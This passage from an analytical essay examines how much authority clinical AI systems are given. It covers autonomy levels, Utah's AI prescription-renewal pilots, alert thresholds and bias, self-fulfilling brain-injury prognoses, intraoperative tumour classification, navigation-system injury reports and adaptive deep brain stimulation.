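No system yet reaches A4. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) uses a simpler scale, whose top level is software that runs a whole process from taking an image to arranging follow-up. The paper reports that no current system fully achieves this level. Brain stimulators that adjust themselves to the patient's signals come closer than most, but they work within limits a doctor has set.

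Liu and Liu classify tasks and their actions rather than products, so one program can work at two levels. In MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Nobody approved that choice case by case, so it is A3. Radiologists still decided whether to call a woman back for more tests, with the software's marks as advice, so that decision is A1.

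A2 is the level most likely to be adopted in name but not followed in practice. It requires authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who releases 40 prepared orders in ten minutes has approved them explicitly, but the approval is hardly informed. The software is then effectively working at A3, although nobody has tested whether it is safe at that level.

The levels are also a poor guide to how much an output influences people. Leivaditis and colleagues want hospitals to regulate systems by their actual influence on decisions. A surgical risk score is only A1, but a patient labelled "high risk" can end up treated as "not a candidate" without anyone having decided that. Losing a heart operation this way is far more serious for a patient than having blood pressure tablets renewed by software at A3. Liu and Liu include influence in their description of a system,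 but they set its level by who authorises and executes the action. A hospital that scrutinised only systems at A2 and above would therefore miss the risk score.

### Permission and evidence

For each delegated task, Liu and Liu propose two documents. An automation scope of practice, modelled on the rules about what a nurse or pharmacist may do, records what the software may do and under which conditions. An autonomy safety case links that permission to evidence from the place where the software will run, and lists the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions fail, the hospital withholds the action, moves the software down a level or suspends it.

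For the defibrillator, the scope might name the heart rhythms that justify a shock, and the safety case would include how often it shocks patients who don't need it. Separating the scope from the safety case is useful because a clear permission can rest on poor evidence. Liu and Liu acknowledge that their examples don't show that any delegated action is safe, and that someone still has to test whether different people would assign the same system to the same level. They also hold that more autonomy is optional, so a hospital may reasonably keep a system at A1 or A2 permanently.

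### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has come closest to trying this. Its AI office and a regulator can agree to waive a state rule for one company for a limited time. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using a chatbot to renew prescriptions. According to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the patient proves their identity and answers questions about their medical history. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database, then either renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor.

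The pilot was initially limited to 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The chatbot cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. In the first phase, a doctor authorises every renewal, so the software works at A2. In the second phase, it may send renewals straight to the pharmacist, which would be A3.

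The evidence is thinner. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages come to roughly this:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor asked for more information, second doctor approved | 43 |
| Neither doctor approved | 22 |
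| AI passed the patient to a doctor | 280 |
| Reviewing doctor agreed that this was appropriate | 193 |
| Reviewing doctor found it overly cautious | 87 |

Doctronic can report 91% agreement with its renewals, or 97% if approval by either doctor counts. The higher figure favors the company because second doctors reviewed only cases the first had not approved, so their reviews could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

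Doctors often disagree about the same patient, so some disagreement with the AI is normal. Utah's office explains in *Regulatory Relief Process* that it therefore expects companies to compare how often human reviewers disagree with the AI to how often they disagree with each other. The State of Utah reports in slides that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This agreement is reassuring about consistency, but doctors who agree can all be wrong, and the chatbot chose which questions to ask the patient.

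About three months into the pilot, the office's status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. The pilot was still in its first phase in August. Its initial term ran to October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (November 2026) reports that the state had kept the programme despite the medical licensing board's protest but removed two drugs. All of these results come from a system in which a doctor had to approve every prescription renewal, so they cannot show what would happen without that approval.

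Under the original agreement, the software could advance to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total, or about 1.3 for each drug on the list. The office has since changed this to 250 in each group of drugs, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement, but if a drug group caused serious harm in one renewal in 1,000, there would be a 78% chance that 250 renewals included no such case. In the second phase, the company plans to check 10% of cases. If 22 of every 720 renewals were still doubtful, it would find about two of the 22, perhaps after the patients had started taking the tablets. Pharmacists may catch some of the rest, as they can also refer a renewal to a doctor.

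Other Utah pilots have different tests. A psychiatric renewal service must reach more than 98% agreement over 250 cases reviewed in advance, then more than 99% over 1,000 reviewed afterwards. In October 2026 Nolla Health began offering new AI-written prescriptions for eight topical acne treatments. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, those for the next 400 patients weekly afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. The risk is low because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

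Every prescription in these pilots carries a licensed doctor's name, even when the doctor has approved only the protocol that the software follows. This gives patients someone to hold accountable. The doctor should be responsible for the protocol, but it would be unfair to blame her for an error in a case she never saw.

### The case for leaving every decision to a clinician

Hospitals mostly work on the principle that the clinician always decides. The simplest argument for this is that whoever must answer for a decision should make it. Shared CAIRE, a British project on AI decision support, found that clinicians and actors playing patients all expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. It concluded that preserving clinicians' autonomy was crucial. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told the *Los Angeles Times* that AI should not practise medicine on its own,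 and doubted that it could meet the high standards required to do so.

A clinician can also respond to things nobody planned for. A patient asking for a routine renewal may mention in passing that she has been giving her tablets to her husband. A doctor would stop and ask why, but software will do so only if its design or training prepared it for something similar.

But the principle is hard to hold without exceptions. An implanted defibrillator has to act on its own, because a patient whose heart has stopped pumping cannot wait for a cardiologist. A defender of the principle can fairly say that the cardiologist decided when she implanted the device and chose its settings, but this gives up the claim that a clinician must decide each case. The same reasoning would allow a doctor to approve a protocol for renewing prescriptions and let software apply it.

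Requiring a clinician's decision can also lower accuracy, when the clinician overrides a better system, and it makes patients wait. A rule that a doctor must decide does not help a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets because no appointment is available. The expectation that the clinician will be blamed is a weak reason to give her every decision, because liability can be reassigned. It may be a better reason to change the law or the hospital's contracts.

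### The case for whoever performs better

The opposing view is that each task should go to the clinician or the machine, whichever does it better, because patients care more about a correct diagnosis than about who made it. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) argues for delegating authority to AI instead of leaving it all with clinicians, as is done now. Leivaditis and colleagues defend a large role for surgeons but accept part of this view. A surgeon who ignores a well-validated model merely because she prefers her own experience can harm her patients, and they think this may be as irresponsible as following a model uncritically.

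MASAI is the best test of this view. In the trial, AI-supported screening found more cancers with much less reading. Its sensitivity in the 2026 results was 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists, and false alarms were no more common. Given these results, a health service would need a good reason to require two readers for every mammogram.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial's AI group. Because the trial never tested software reading alone, it supports letting software decide how many radiologists should read a mammogram, but not letting software read mammograms without a radiologist.

 

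Whether a machine does better also depends on what researchers measure. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a study by Sinha and colleagues of 227,087 adults who had heart surgery in the United Kingdom. The best machine learning model had an AUC of about 0.834, compared with about 0.818 for the standard score. The improvement was real but small, and a surgeon needs more than a better prediction of death to decide whether to operate. If a patient has a 20% chance of dying in surgery, the surgeon also needs to know his chance of dying without it and what he would gain by surviving.

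In another study, surgeons who planned lung operations with 3D software carried out the planned procedure in 97.3% of cases, compared with 80.0% for those who used ordinary scans. The two groups' patients did about equally well on the measures that matter most to patients.

### The case for dividing diagnosis from treatment

UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 commentary in which two American physicians, Parsons and Rodman, propose how to divide decisions between clinicians and machines. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks and expect it to take on more of them. Choosing what to do next is different, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. They describe the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering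 for the decision that follows".

Suppose an 82-year-old man has a narrowed heart valve, and software diagnoses it correctly. Trials favour an operation because patients who have the operation live longer. But he looks after his wife, who has dementia, and he most fears having a stroke in the next few months, before he has arranged care for her. Waiting may be right for him even though it lowers his chance of survival. An accurate diagnosis can't settle whether he should wait, and a doctor who agrees to wait has to be able to defend that decision.

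Parsons and Rodman also argue that a clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose. This is less convincing, because the doctor's stake differs from the patient's. A surgeon who worries about her mortality figures may refuse a risky operation that a patient badly wants, and fear of lawsuits leads to unnecessary tests. Accountability helps patients when doctors must answer for whether they served their patients' goals. Leivaditis and colleagues usefully add that some authority belongs to the patient and that neither software nor surgeon can take it over.

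The authors add that a clinician owns a decision only if they still reason about it, a condition hospitals could easily overlook. A doctor with two minutes to approve a treatment plan owns it in name only. If hospitals let AI diagnose in order to save time, they would have to set aside some of the time saved for discussing treatment.

Of the three views, this one deals best with decisions that depend on what a patient wants. It is less useful for renewing a prescription that a stable patient has taken for ten years, where there is little left to weigh. Software can reasonably cross the delegation boundary for such renewals, and for eye screening, if tests show that it performs well and staff can notice and reverse its mistakes in time. Utah's office applies a similar rule and requires more evidence when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo.

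### When the clinician and the machine disagree

Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement" for settling conflicts between a doctor's diagnosis and an AI system's. The AI gives the second opinion that a colleague would otherwise have given. If it agrees with the doctor in charge, she goes ahead, and if it disagrees, she asks a colleague. This uses AI as widely as possible and saves colleagues' time for disputed cases. It also spares the doctor from overruling an opaque system alone.

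A hypothetical example shows how the rule could help. Suppose 1,000 scans need a yes-or-no answer, and each doctor and the system are right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the first doctor and the system will disagree on about 180 scans, and a second doctor will settle about 162 of those correctly.

| | Extra human readings | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor alone | 0 | 900 |
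| Rule of disagreement | 180 | 972 |
| Two doctors read every scan and a third settles disputes | 1,180 | 972 |
| Rule of disagreement, if half of the doctor's errors are also the system's | 100 | 940 |

At ten minutes each, the 180 extra readings take 30 hours and prevent 72 errors, or 25 minutes per error. That seems a good use of time, although the rule never sends a second doctor the 50 scans in the last row, on which the first doctor and the system make the same mistake. Disputed scans are also probably harder than average. If the second doctor were right about only 70% of the 180, the total in the second row would fall from 972 to 936.

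The rule would work badly for sepsis alerts. At the Michigan hospital, the model wrongly flagged about 163 of every 1,000 patients. A doctor who correctly dismissed all of these alerts would still have to call a colleague 163 times, which would take about 27 hours at ten minutes per call. In an emergency, waiting for the colleague could harm the patient.

The rule also makes agreeing with the system easier than disagreeing. A resident who rejects its answer at three in the morning has to wake a consultant before going ahead, so some residents will stop disagreeing. A hospital could reduce this pressure by requiring a second opinion only when a decision is hard to reverse and there is time to get one, and by also reviewing a random sample of cases in which the resident and the system agreed. Ideally, the second doctor should not know which opinion came from the machine.

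Doctronic's first phase followed a similar rule. A second doctor reviewed cases where the first had not approved the AI's renewal, and usually agreed with the AI. The first doctors may have been too cautious, or the second doctors, who worked for the same company, may have been too lenient. Independent reviewers could help determine which.

### The value judgement in an alert threshold

Dividing diagnosis from values is harder than it sounds, because an alert already contains a value judgement. Suppose missing a case is *r* times as bad as raising a false alarm. If a patient's chance of having the disease is *p*, the expected harm of staying silent is *p* × *r*, and the expected harm of an alert is (1 − *p*) × 1. An alert is worthwhile when the first is larger, which is when

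*p* > 1 / (1 + *r*).

If a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should alert when the risk reaches 10%. If it is 49 times as bad, the software should alert at 2%. Whoever sets the alert at 10% has therefore in effect judged a missed case to be 9 times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody discussed it. More data can make the estimated risk, *p*, more accurate, but it cannot determine how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm, *r*.

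When a resource is scarce, the alert threshold also affects who gets it. Suppose three patients arrive at a hospital that has one intensive care bed left for the night. Software alerts the bed manager when a patient's predicted risk of dying passes the threshold, and the manager gives the bed to the first patient who triggers an alert.

| Patient | Arrives | Risk of dying on an ordinary ward | Risk of dying in the bed | Reduction |
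|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 pm | 12% | 4% | 8 points |
| Ben | 10 pm | 20% | 14% | 6 points |
| Carla | Midnight | 40% | 37% | 3 points |

Anna gets the bed if the cut-off is 10%, Ben if it is 15%, and Carla if it is 30%. The software's predictions are the same in each case and may all be accurate. With the 30% cut-off, if Carla never came, the bed would stay empty while Anna and Ben remained on ordinary wards.

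Doctors and philosophers have defended both giving the bed to the patient in the most danger, here Carla, and giving it to the patient it would help most, here Anna. A hospital that adopts the 30% cut-off follows the first principle, perhaps without noticing, because the software predicts risk and not benefit. Patients who don't get the bed will probably never learn that the cut-off was the reason. The hospital should therefore choose the cut-off openly, with clinicians and patients involved, and record its reasons in the scope of practice.

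Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Leivaditis and colleagues warn that if doctors reduce treatment because a model predicts death, the patient may die as a result, and the prediction will then count as correct. They argue that such a prediction may inform a decision to limit life support but should never determine it alone.

### Justice and the choice of what to predict

A value judgement can also enter earlier, when developers choose what a model predicts. The program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019, for example, used health costs to find patients who needed extra care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has good access to doctors and will cost $10,000 next year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and will cost $7,000. With a cut-off of $9,000, only the first patient, who already gets more care, receives extra help, even though the model predicted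 both costs perfectly.

This case raises a difficulty for the view that tasks should go to whichever of the clinician or the machine performs better. The program predicted costs well, so checking only those predictions would not have revealed a fault. The researchers discovered the bias only because they compared the number of illnesses in Black and white patients with the same score.

The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked primary care doctors to consider others who scored above the middle of the range. The doctors corrected only a small part of the bias, much less than a model trained to predict illness would have.

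The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they worked on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%. New York's regulators also asked the manufacturer's parent company to stop using the program unless it could show that the program did not discriminate.

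The remedy depended on people who could see the results for thousands of patients and change what the model predicted. A doctor allowed to override the program could have added a patient she was worried about, but she could not have noticed that patients she had never met were missing from the list. A hospital therefore also has to give someone the authority to examine the whole list and change how the software produces it.

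## Four decisions in neurosurgery and nearby surgery

Changing what a program predicts can help the next patients on a hospital's list, but a neurosurgeon often cannot correct a mistake. Brain tissue does not grow back, and an error of a few millimetres can leave a patient unable to speak or use an arm. The surgeon may have only minutes to decide, and many of her patients are in a coma or under anaesthetic and cannot tell her what they want. Koryciński and colleagues point out that she also has to combine records, scans, monitoring and what she finds during the operation.

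Recent reviews of the ethics mostly agree that software should advise and the surgeon should be responsible for the result. Vuleković, Ganau and colleagues (2026), in *The Analog-to-Digital Evolution of Neurosurgery*, argue that digital tools add to the surgeon's responsibilities, because she must verify their outputs and override them when necessary. Patel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *A narrative review on artificial intelligence in neurosurgery*, worry that surgeons who rely too much on AI will lose judgement and skill. Singh, Dangi and Pokharel (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, conclude that AI is not ready to make neurosurgical decisions independently, partly because testing is weak. Of 60 studies of models for strokes and other diseases of the brain's blood vessels, only 10 had tested the model on an independent set of patients.

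These reviews collect other people's findings, and none measured whether surgeons can do the checking expected of them. Whether they can depends heavily on the decision.

| Decision | Output | Time to check it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to continue treatment after a severe brain injury | A probability of death or disability | Usually days | Doctors and the patient's family |
| How much of a brain tumour to remove | The type of tumour, with a confidence score | Minutes, during the operation | The surgeon, advised by a pathologist |
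| Where to move an instrument near the base of the skull | The instrument's position on a scan | Seconds | The surgeon |
| How strongly to stimulate the brain in Parkinson's disease | A change in the current | None before the change | The device, within limits set by a clinician |

### Prognosis after severe brain injury

After a severe head injury or a cardiac arrest, doctors have to judge whether an unconscious patient is likely to recover, and software can give them a probability. For example, *Dynamic prediction of mortality after traumatic brain injury* (Raj, Wennervirta and colleagues, 2022) describes a machine learning algorithm that updates its prediction of whether a patient with a head injury will die.

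According to the ethics paper *Burying our mistakes*, doctors are more likely to limit treatment when they think the patient has little chance of surviving, for example less than 10%. They may decide against a ventilator, monitoring of the pressure inside the skull, or surgery. As many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. *Outcome in Patients with Isolated Moderate to Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* cites four studies in which the rate of withdrawal ranged from 45.0% to 86.6%, probably because of differences in geography and culture. The predictions of a model trained on hospital records therefore reflect both how badly the patients were injured and how readily their doctors stopped treatment.

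A self-fulfilling prediction helps bring about the outcome it predicts. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old man in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, and his doctors and family agree to withdraw life support. He dies, so nobody will ever find out if the prognosis was wrong.

A model trained on deaths like this can cause more of them. Suppose 100 patients have the same severe injury on their scans. With full treatment, 70 would die and 30 would survive, but doctors cannot tell which. They withdraw treatment from 80 patients in the first few days, and all 80 die. Of the 20 they continue to treat, 14 die and 6 survive. A model trained on these records estimates a 94% risk of death for patients with this injury, although the risk with full treatment is 70%. The hospital adopts the model. When the next 100 such patients arrive,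 doctors see the 94% estimate and withdraw treatment from all of them, and all 100 die, including 30 who would have survived with full treatment.

The table also includes 100 patients with milder injuries, who always get full treatment. The last column gives the model's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | Deaths, severe injury | Deaths, milder injury | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
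| Everyone gets full treatment | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.81 |
| Doctors withdraw treatment from 80 with severe injuries (the training records) | 94 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.92 |
| Doctors follow the model and withdraw treatment from all 100 | 100 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.95 |

The model appears more accurate as more patients die unnecessarily. If the hospital checked it, the model would seem to slightly underestimate deaths, since it predicted 94 and there were 100. Retraining would raise its prediction to 100%.

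The problem is more general than this example. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) studied a simplified case with two groups of patients. They considered a hospital that used to treat everyone and starts treating only patients with a good predicted outcome. They proved that if the treatment helps both groups, the AUC will stay the same or rise, even though the patients who lose the treatment do worse. If a model instead leads doctors to treat high-risk patients whom they previously left untreated, and the treatment works, the AUC falls because the model has helped. A hospital that monitors only accuracy could therefore keep a harmful model and withdraw a useful one.

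Nobody knows how often this happens to patients with brain injuries, but some patients with very poor prospects do recover. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible coma score had a favourable outcome six months later. It also describes patients who recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawing treatment to allow for organ donation. *Favourable outcome in a subset of ultra-severe traumatic brain injury patients* reports that the few who recovered almost completely tended to be young, without other serious illnesses, and without fixed pupils in both eyes.

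There is also evidence that careful prognosis can avoid the problem. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital that kept treating some cardiac arrest patients despite poor test results. The researchers followed these patients and found no unexpected late recoveries. But the hospital combined several kinds of test and usually observed patients for at least seven days before deciding, so its results are weak evidence about predictions made on the first day after a head injury.

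A doctor can test some of the evidence behind a prediction by examining the pupils again, repeating the scan and waiting. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours before deciding to withdraw treatment, but a surgeon deciding whether to operate on a swelling brain does not have that long. Neither doctor can learn from the patient how many deaths in the training data followed withdrawal of treatment, so the developer has to provide that information.

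Developers cannot solve the problem by leaving out patients whose treatment was withdrawn. Doctors tend to continue treating the patients they are most hopeful about, so a model trained only on patients whose treatment continued would probably be too optimistic about the others. *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients* tries to account for withdrawal but acknowledges that the bias is difficult to remove completely.

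A hospital can reconstruct from its logs what the model predicted and who decided to stop treatment, but not whether the patient would have lived if treatment had continued. The most informative cases are those in which treatment continued despite a prediction of a poor outcome, perhaps because the family asked for it, and hospitals should follow these patients closely.

The doctors and the family decide, guided by what the patient said or wrote earlier. They consider more than survival, since some of the 30 potential survivors in the example might have been left with disabilities they would have found unbearable. Patel and colleagues warn that statistics such as life expectancy may not match what a patient values. Withdrawing treatment can be the right choice even when the prognosis is uncertain, but the family should know how uncertain it is. A doctor using the model in the example should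 tell them that most patients with this injury died after doctors stopped treatment, so the 94% figure does not show how many could have lived.

### Tumour classification during surgery

A surgeon removing a brain tumour must decide how close to cut to healthy tissue, and the best choice depends on the type of tumour. For some childhood tumours, such as one type of ependymoma, removing everything visible improves the patient's prospects. For a diffuse midline glioma with a particular mutation, which doctors consider incurable, it makes more sense to take a sample and protect the patient's quality of life. Surgeons often do not know the exact type before operating. During surgery, a pathologist can freeze a slice of the tumour and examine it under a microscope, but the result is sometimes unclear or wrong. Some patients then need a second operation, and others lose more tissue than necessary.

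Vermeulen, Pagès-Gallego and colleagues (2023), in *Ultra-fast deep-learned CNS tumour classification during surgery*, describe Sturgeon, a neural network that identifies the tumour from its DNA methylation while the operation continues. Methylation is a pattern of small chemical tags on DNA that differs between types of tumour. The standard laboratory test for it takes several days. Sturgeon works as follows:

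1. The surgeon takes a sample about 5 mm across. A pathologist examines part of it, and laboratory staff extract DNA from the rest in 17 to 20 minutes.
2. A nanopore sequencer, a small machine that reads DNA and its methylation directly, runs for up to about 45 minutes. It covers only 0.5% to 4% of the sites that the standard test measures, and nobody knows in advance which ones.
3. Sturgeon calculates a score for each of 91 classes and updates the scores as more data arrive.
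4. If a tumour class reaches a score of 0.95, Sturgeon gives it as the diagnosis. Otherwise it gives no diagnosis.

To prepare the network for incomplete data, the researchers simulated 36.8 million short sequencing runs from 2,801 complete methylation profiles, hiding most of the sites and adding random errors each time. They also adjusted the scores so that, for example, answers with a score of 0.9 would be right about 90% of the time.

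They then tested Sturgeon on stored samples, during 25 operations at two Dutch hospitals, and on public data from another group's sequencing runs.

| Test | Total | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored samples | 50 | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| During surgery | 25 | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| Public data | 415 | 252 | 8 | 155 |

During surgery, the diagnosis took less than 90 minutes from start to finish. Sturgeon gave no diagnosis for seven samples. Four of these contained too few tumour cells, one was a tumour type missing from the training data, and two were otherwise unusual. It is reassuring that Sturgeon returned no diagnosis in these cases rather than an unreliable one. But 18 correct diagnoses are too few to rule out a true error rate of up to about 15%. In the public data, 8 of the 260 diagnoses (about 3%) were wrong, and four of those came from repeated runs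 of a single sample.

A lower cut-off would give more answers and more mistakes. In simulations of children's tumours with 25 minutes of sequencing, a cut-off of 0.95 produced a correct diagnosis 86.2% of the time and a wrong one 0.5% of the time. At 0.8, the figures were 95.3% and 2.0%. A wrong diagnosis can lead the surgeon to leave tumour behind or to remove healthy tissue. She can sometimes operate again to remove remaining tumour, but she cannot replace healthy tissue, so she could reasonably demand more confidence before cutting further than before stopping.

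The surgeon cannot check thousands of methylation sites herself, but she can compare Sturgeon's diagnosis with the scan, the patient's age, the tumour's location and the pathologist's opinion. In two of the operations, the frozen slice suggested an ependymoma, and Sturgeon independently identified the subtype. A second result is particularly useful here because Sturgeon and the pathologist use different evidence, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. Vermeulen and colleagues intend the pathologist to combine the two results and advise the surgeon, who decides how much to remove.

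Mistakes are also easier to find afterwards than with a prognosis, because the tissue still exists and the laboratory can run the slower test to check whether Sturgeon was right. A hospital could do this for every patient and learn its own error rate, although a correct diagnosis does not prove that the surgeon removed the right amount. The trial did not test whether patients lived longer or had fewer disabilities.

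Newer systems use similar data. *Rapid brain tumor classification from sparse epigenomic data* introduced MethyLYZR, which uses a statistical method simpler than a neural network. It treats each site as a separate piece of evidence and ignores missing sites. According to *Neurooncology*, a 2026 review of the field, MethyLYZR was about 95% accurate in simulations with 7,500 sites, which a sequencer can cover in roughly 15 minutes. The method is easier to inspect than a neural network because someone could list how much each site contributed to the result.

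*ROBIN* describes a system that gives an early classification during surgery and continues sequencing for a fuller diagnosis. The system produced this diagnosis within 24 hours for the 90% of cases it could classify, while the standard methylation test took an average of 33 days. *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas*, another 2026 review, reports that researchers have validated a similar system, Rapid-CNS2, at several centres. The review still advises against replacing microscopic examination with these tests, because results can vary with the quality of the DNA, the amount of sequencing and the software that reads the methylation.

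### Navigation near the base of the skull

Navigation systems show surgeons where their instruments are on a scan of the patient's head. One of these systems, TruDi, is used mainly by ear, nose and throat surgeons, who operate in the sinuses, close to the brain and the carotid arteries that supply it with blood. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning software that identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points.

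Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examined reports to the FDA about TruDi. In the roughly three years before the company added AI, the agency received eight unconfirmed reports, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. From then until November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe injuries to at least 10 people. In most of these cases, TruDi had allegedly given the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. One patient reportedly leaked brain fluid from the nose, a surgeon accidentally punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

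Both stroke patients have sued. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence" connecting the system or its AI to any injury, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Reuters could not independently verify the patients' allegations.

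The rise from eight reports to at least 100 does not show that problems became more frequent, because the rate depends on how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi. Suppose they had used it in 10,000 operations before the change, a rate of 8 reports per 10,000. After the change, 100 reports would be the same rate if they had used it in 125,000 operations, but about six times the rate if they had used it in 20,000.

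Many of the reports also lack detail, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one event. Publicity or a lawsuit may prompt people to report problems they would otherwise have ignored, while other problems go unreported. Sinus surgery can injure an artery or cause a leak of brain fluid even when the surgeon uses no navigation system. Both strokes followed operations by the same surgeon, who was a paid consultant to Acclarent, so they are not independent evidence of how TruDi performs elsewhere.

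Even if TruDi did show a wrong position, machine learning might not have caused the error. The scan could have been poorly aligned with the patient's head, which can happen with any navigation system. The company describes AI features that identify anatomy and plan a path, whereas most of the injury reports concern the position of an instrument. The software changes could still have affected both. AI devices can also fail for many reasons unrelated to AI. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

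The reports can neither establish nor rule out that TruDi caused the injuries, but ten reported injuries are a good reason to investigate. Patel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in neurosurgical decision-making*, call for a national registry of adverse events associated with AI. This would help if it recorded the software version and the number of operations as well as the injuries, because investigators could then compare injury rates before and after an update.

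A surgeon can check a navigation system in seconds by touching a visible landmark with an instrument and checking that the screen shows the instrument there. This confirms the position only at that place and time. In brain surgery, the tissue moves once the surgeon opens the skull and fluid drains, so the scan gradually becomes less accurate. Vuleković and colleagues want surgeons to recognise when this has happened and rely instead on direct vision, a new scan or an ultrasound. They also warn that virtual images can make surgeons overconfident near the base of the skull.

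Surgeons need enough skill of their own to notice when decision support is wrong. In *Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence in Neurosurgery*, Panesar, Kliot and colleagues (2020) warned that automation could weaken doctors' skills and vigilance, as it had in aviation. The warning is plausible, but the paper is a narrative review, not a study of surgeons who had lost these skills.

To reconstruct an accident, investigators would need a recording of the navigation screen, the alignment data, the software version and, ideally, video from inside the nose. They could compare where the screen showed the instrument with where it actually was. A short report filed weeks later cannot replace these records.

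The surgeon decides where to move the instrument, and Vuleković and colleagues hold her legally and professionally responsible when the navigation system is wrong. Holding her responsible is fair if she ignored a landmark that plainly contradicted the screen. If the system passed her check and then failed while bone hid the artery, blaming her alone would protect whoever supplied or approved a faulty update.

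### Deep brain stimulation that adjusts itself

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes in the brain and connects them to a device that sends electrical pulses. The pulses can relieve the slowness and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. A patient's symptoms vary during the day as medication takes effect and wears off, but a conventional device delivers constant stimulation until a clinician changes the settings. An adaptive device adjusts the strength of the stimulation itself. According to *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*, the FDA has approved adaptive stimulation only for Parkinson's disease.

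The device measures beta activity, brain waves at about 13 to 30 cycles per second, which tend to be stronger when a patient is slow and stiff. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods. With a single threshold, the device responds quickly when beta activity rises above a set level. With a dual threshold, it adjusts the current every 2.5 to 5 minutes to keep beta activity between two levels. That gives it 288 to 576 chances a day to change the treatment, or at least 25,000 between visits three months apart, which is too many for anyone to approve individually.

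The main evidence comes from the ADAPT-PD trial, reported in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025). It enrolled people who were already stable on constant stimulation, and the main measure was how many hours a day they could move well without troublesome involuntary movements. The trial counted adaptive stimulation as successful for a patient if it reduced these hours by no more than one standard deviation, a fairly lenient test. The table combines results from Koeglsperger and colleagues with side effects reported by the manufacturer, Medtronic.

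| | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Met the trial's main target | 79% | 91% |
| Did better than with constant stimulation | 13 patients | 22 patients |
| Did worse than with constant stimulation | 16 patients | 13 patients |
| Had side effects from stimulation | 8 of 35 | 5 of 40 |

None of the side effects was serious. On average, patients gained roughly an hour of good time a day, which is near the smallest improvement patients would find worthwhile. Koeglsperger and colleagues point out that clinicians can probably achieve similar gains by reprogramming a conventional device. Results also varied widely, and many patients did worse.

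*Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* notes that patients comparing adaptive with constant stimulation knew which one they were getting, so their expectations may have affected the results. Of the 45 who entered the long-term phase, 44 continued with adaptive stimulation and 63% reported better movement, but quality-of-life scores did not change.

Smaller studies are also mixed. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, eight patients reported better overall well-being with adaptive stimulation, and six chose to keep it, but they knew which treatment they were receiving. In *Beta burst-driven adaptive deep brain stimulation for gait impairment*, a double-blind study of seven people, adaptive stimulation helped walking about as much as constant stimulation. Cui, Choi and colleagues (2026) say in *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive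 deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* that research on long-term use at home is still limited.

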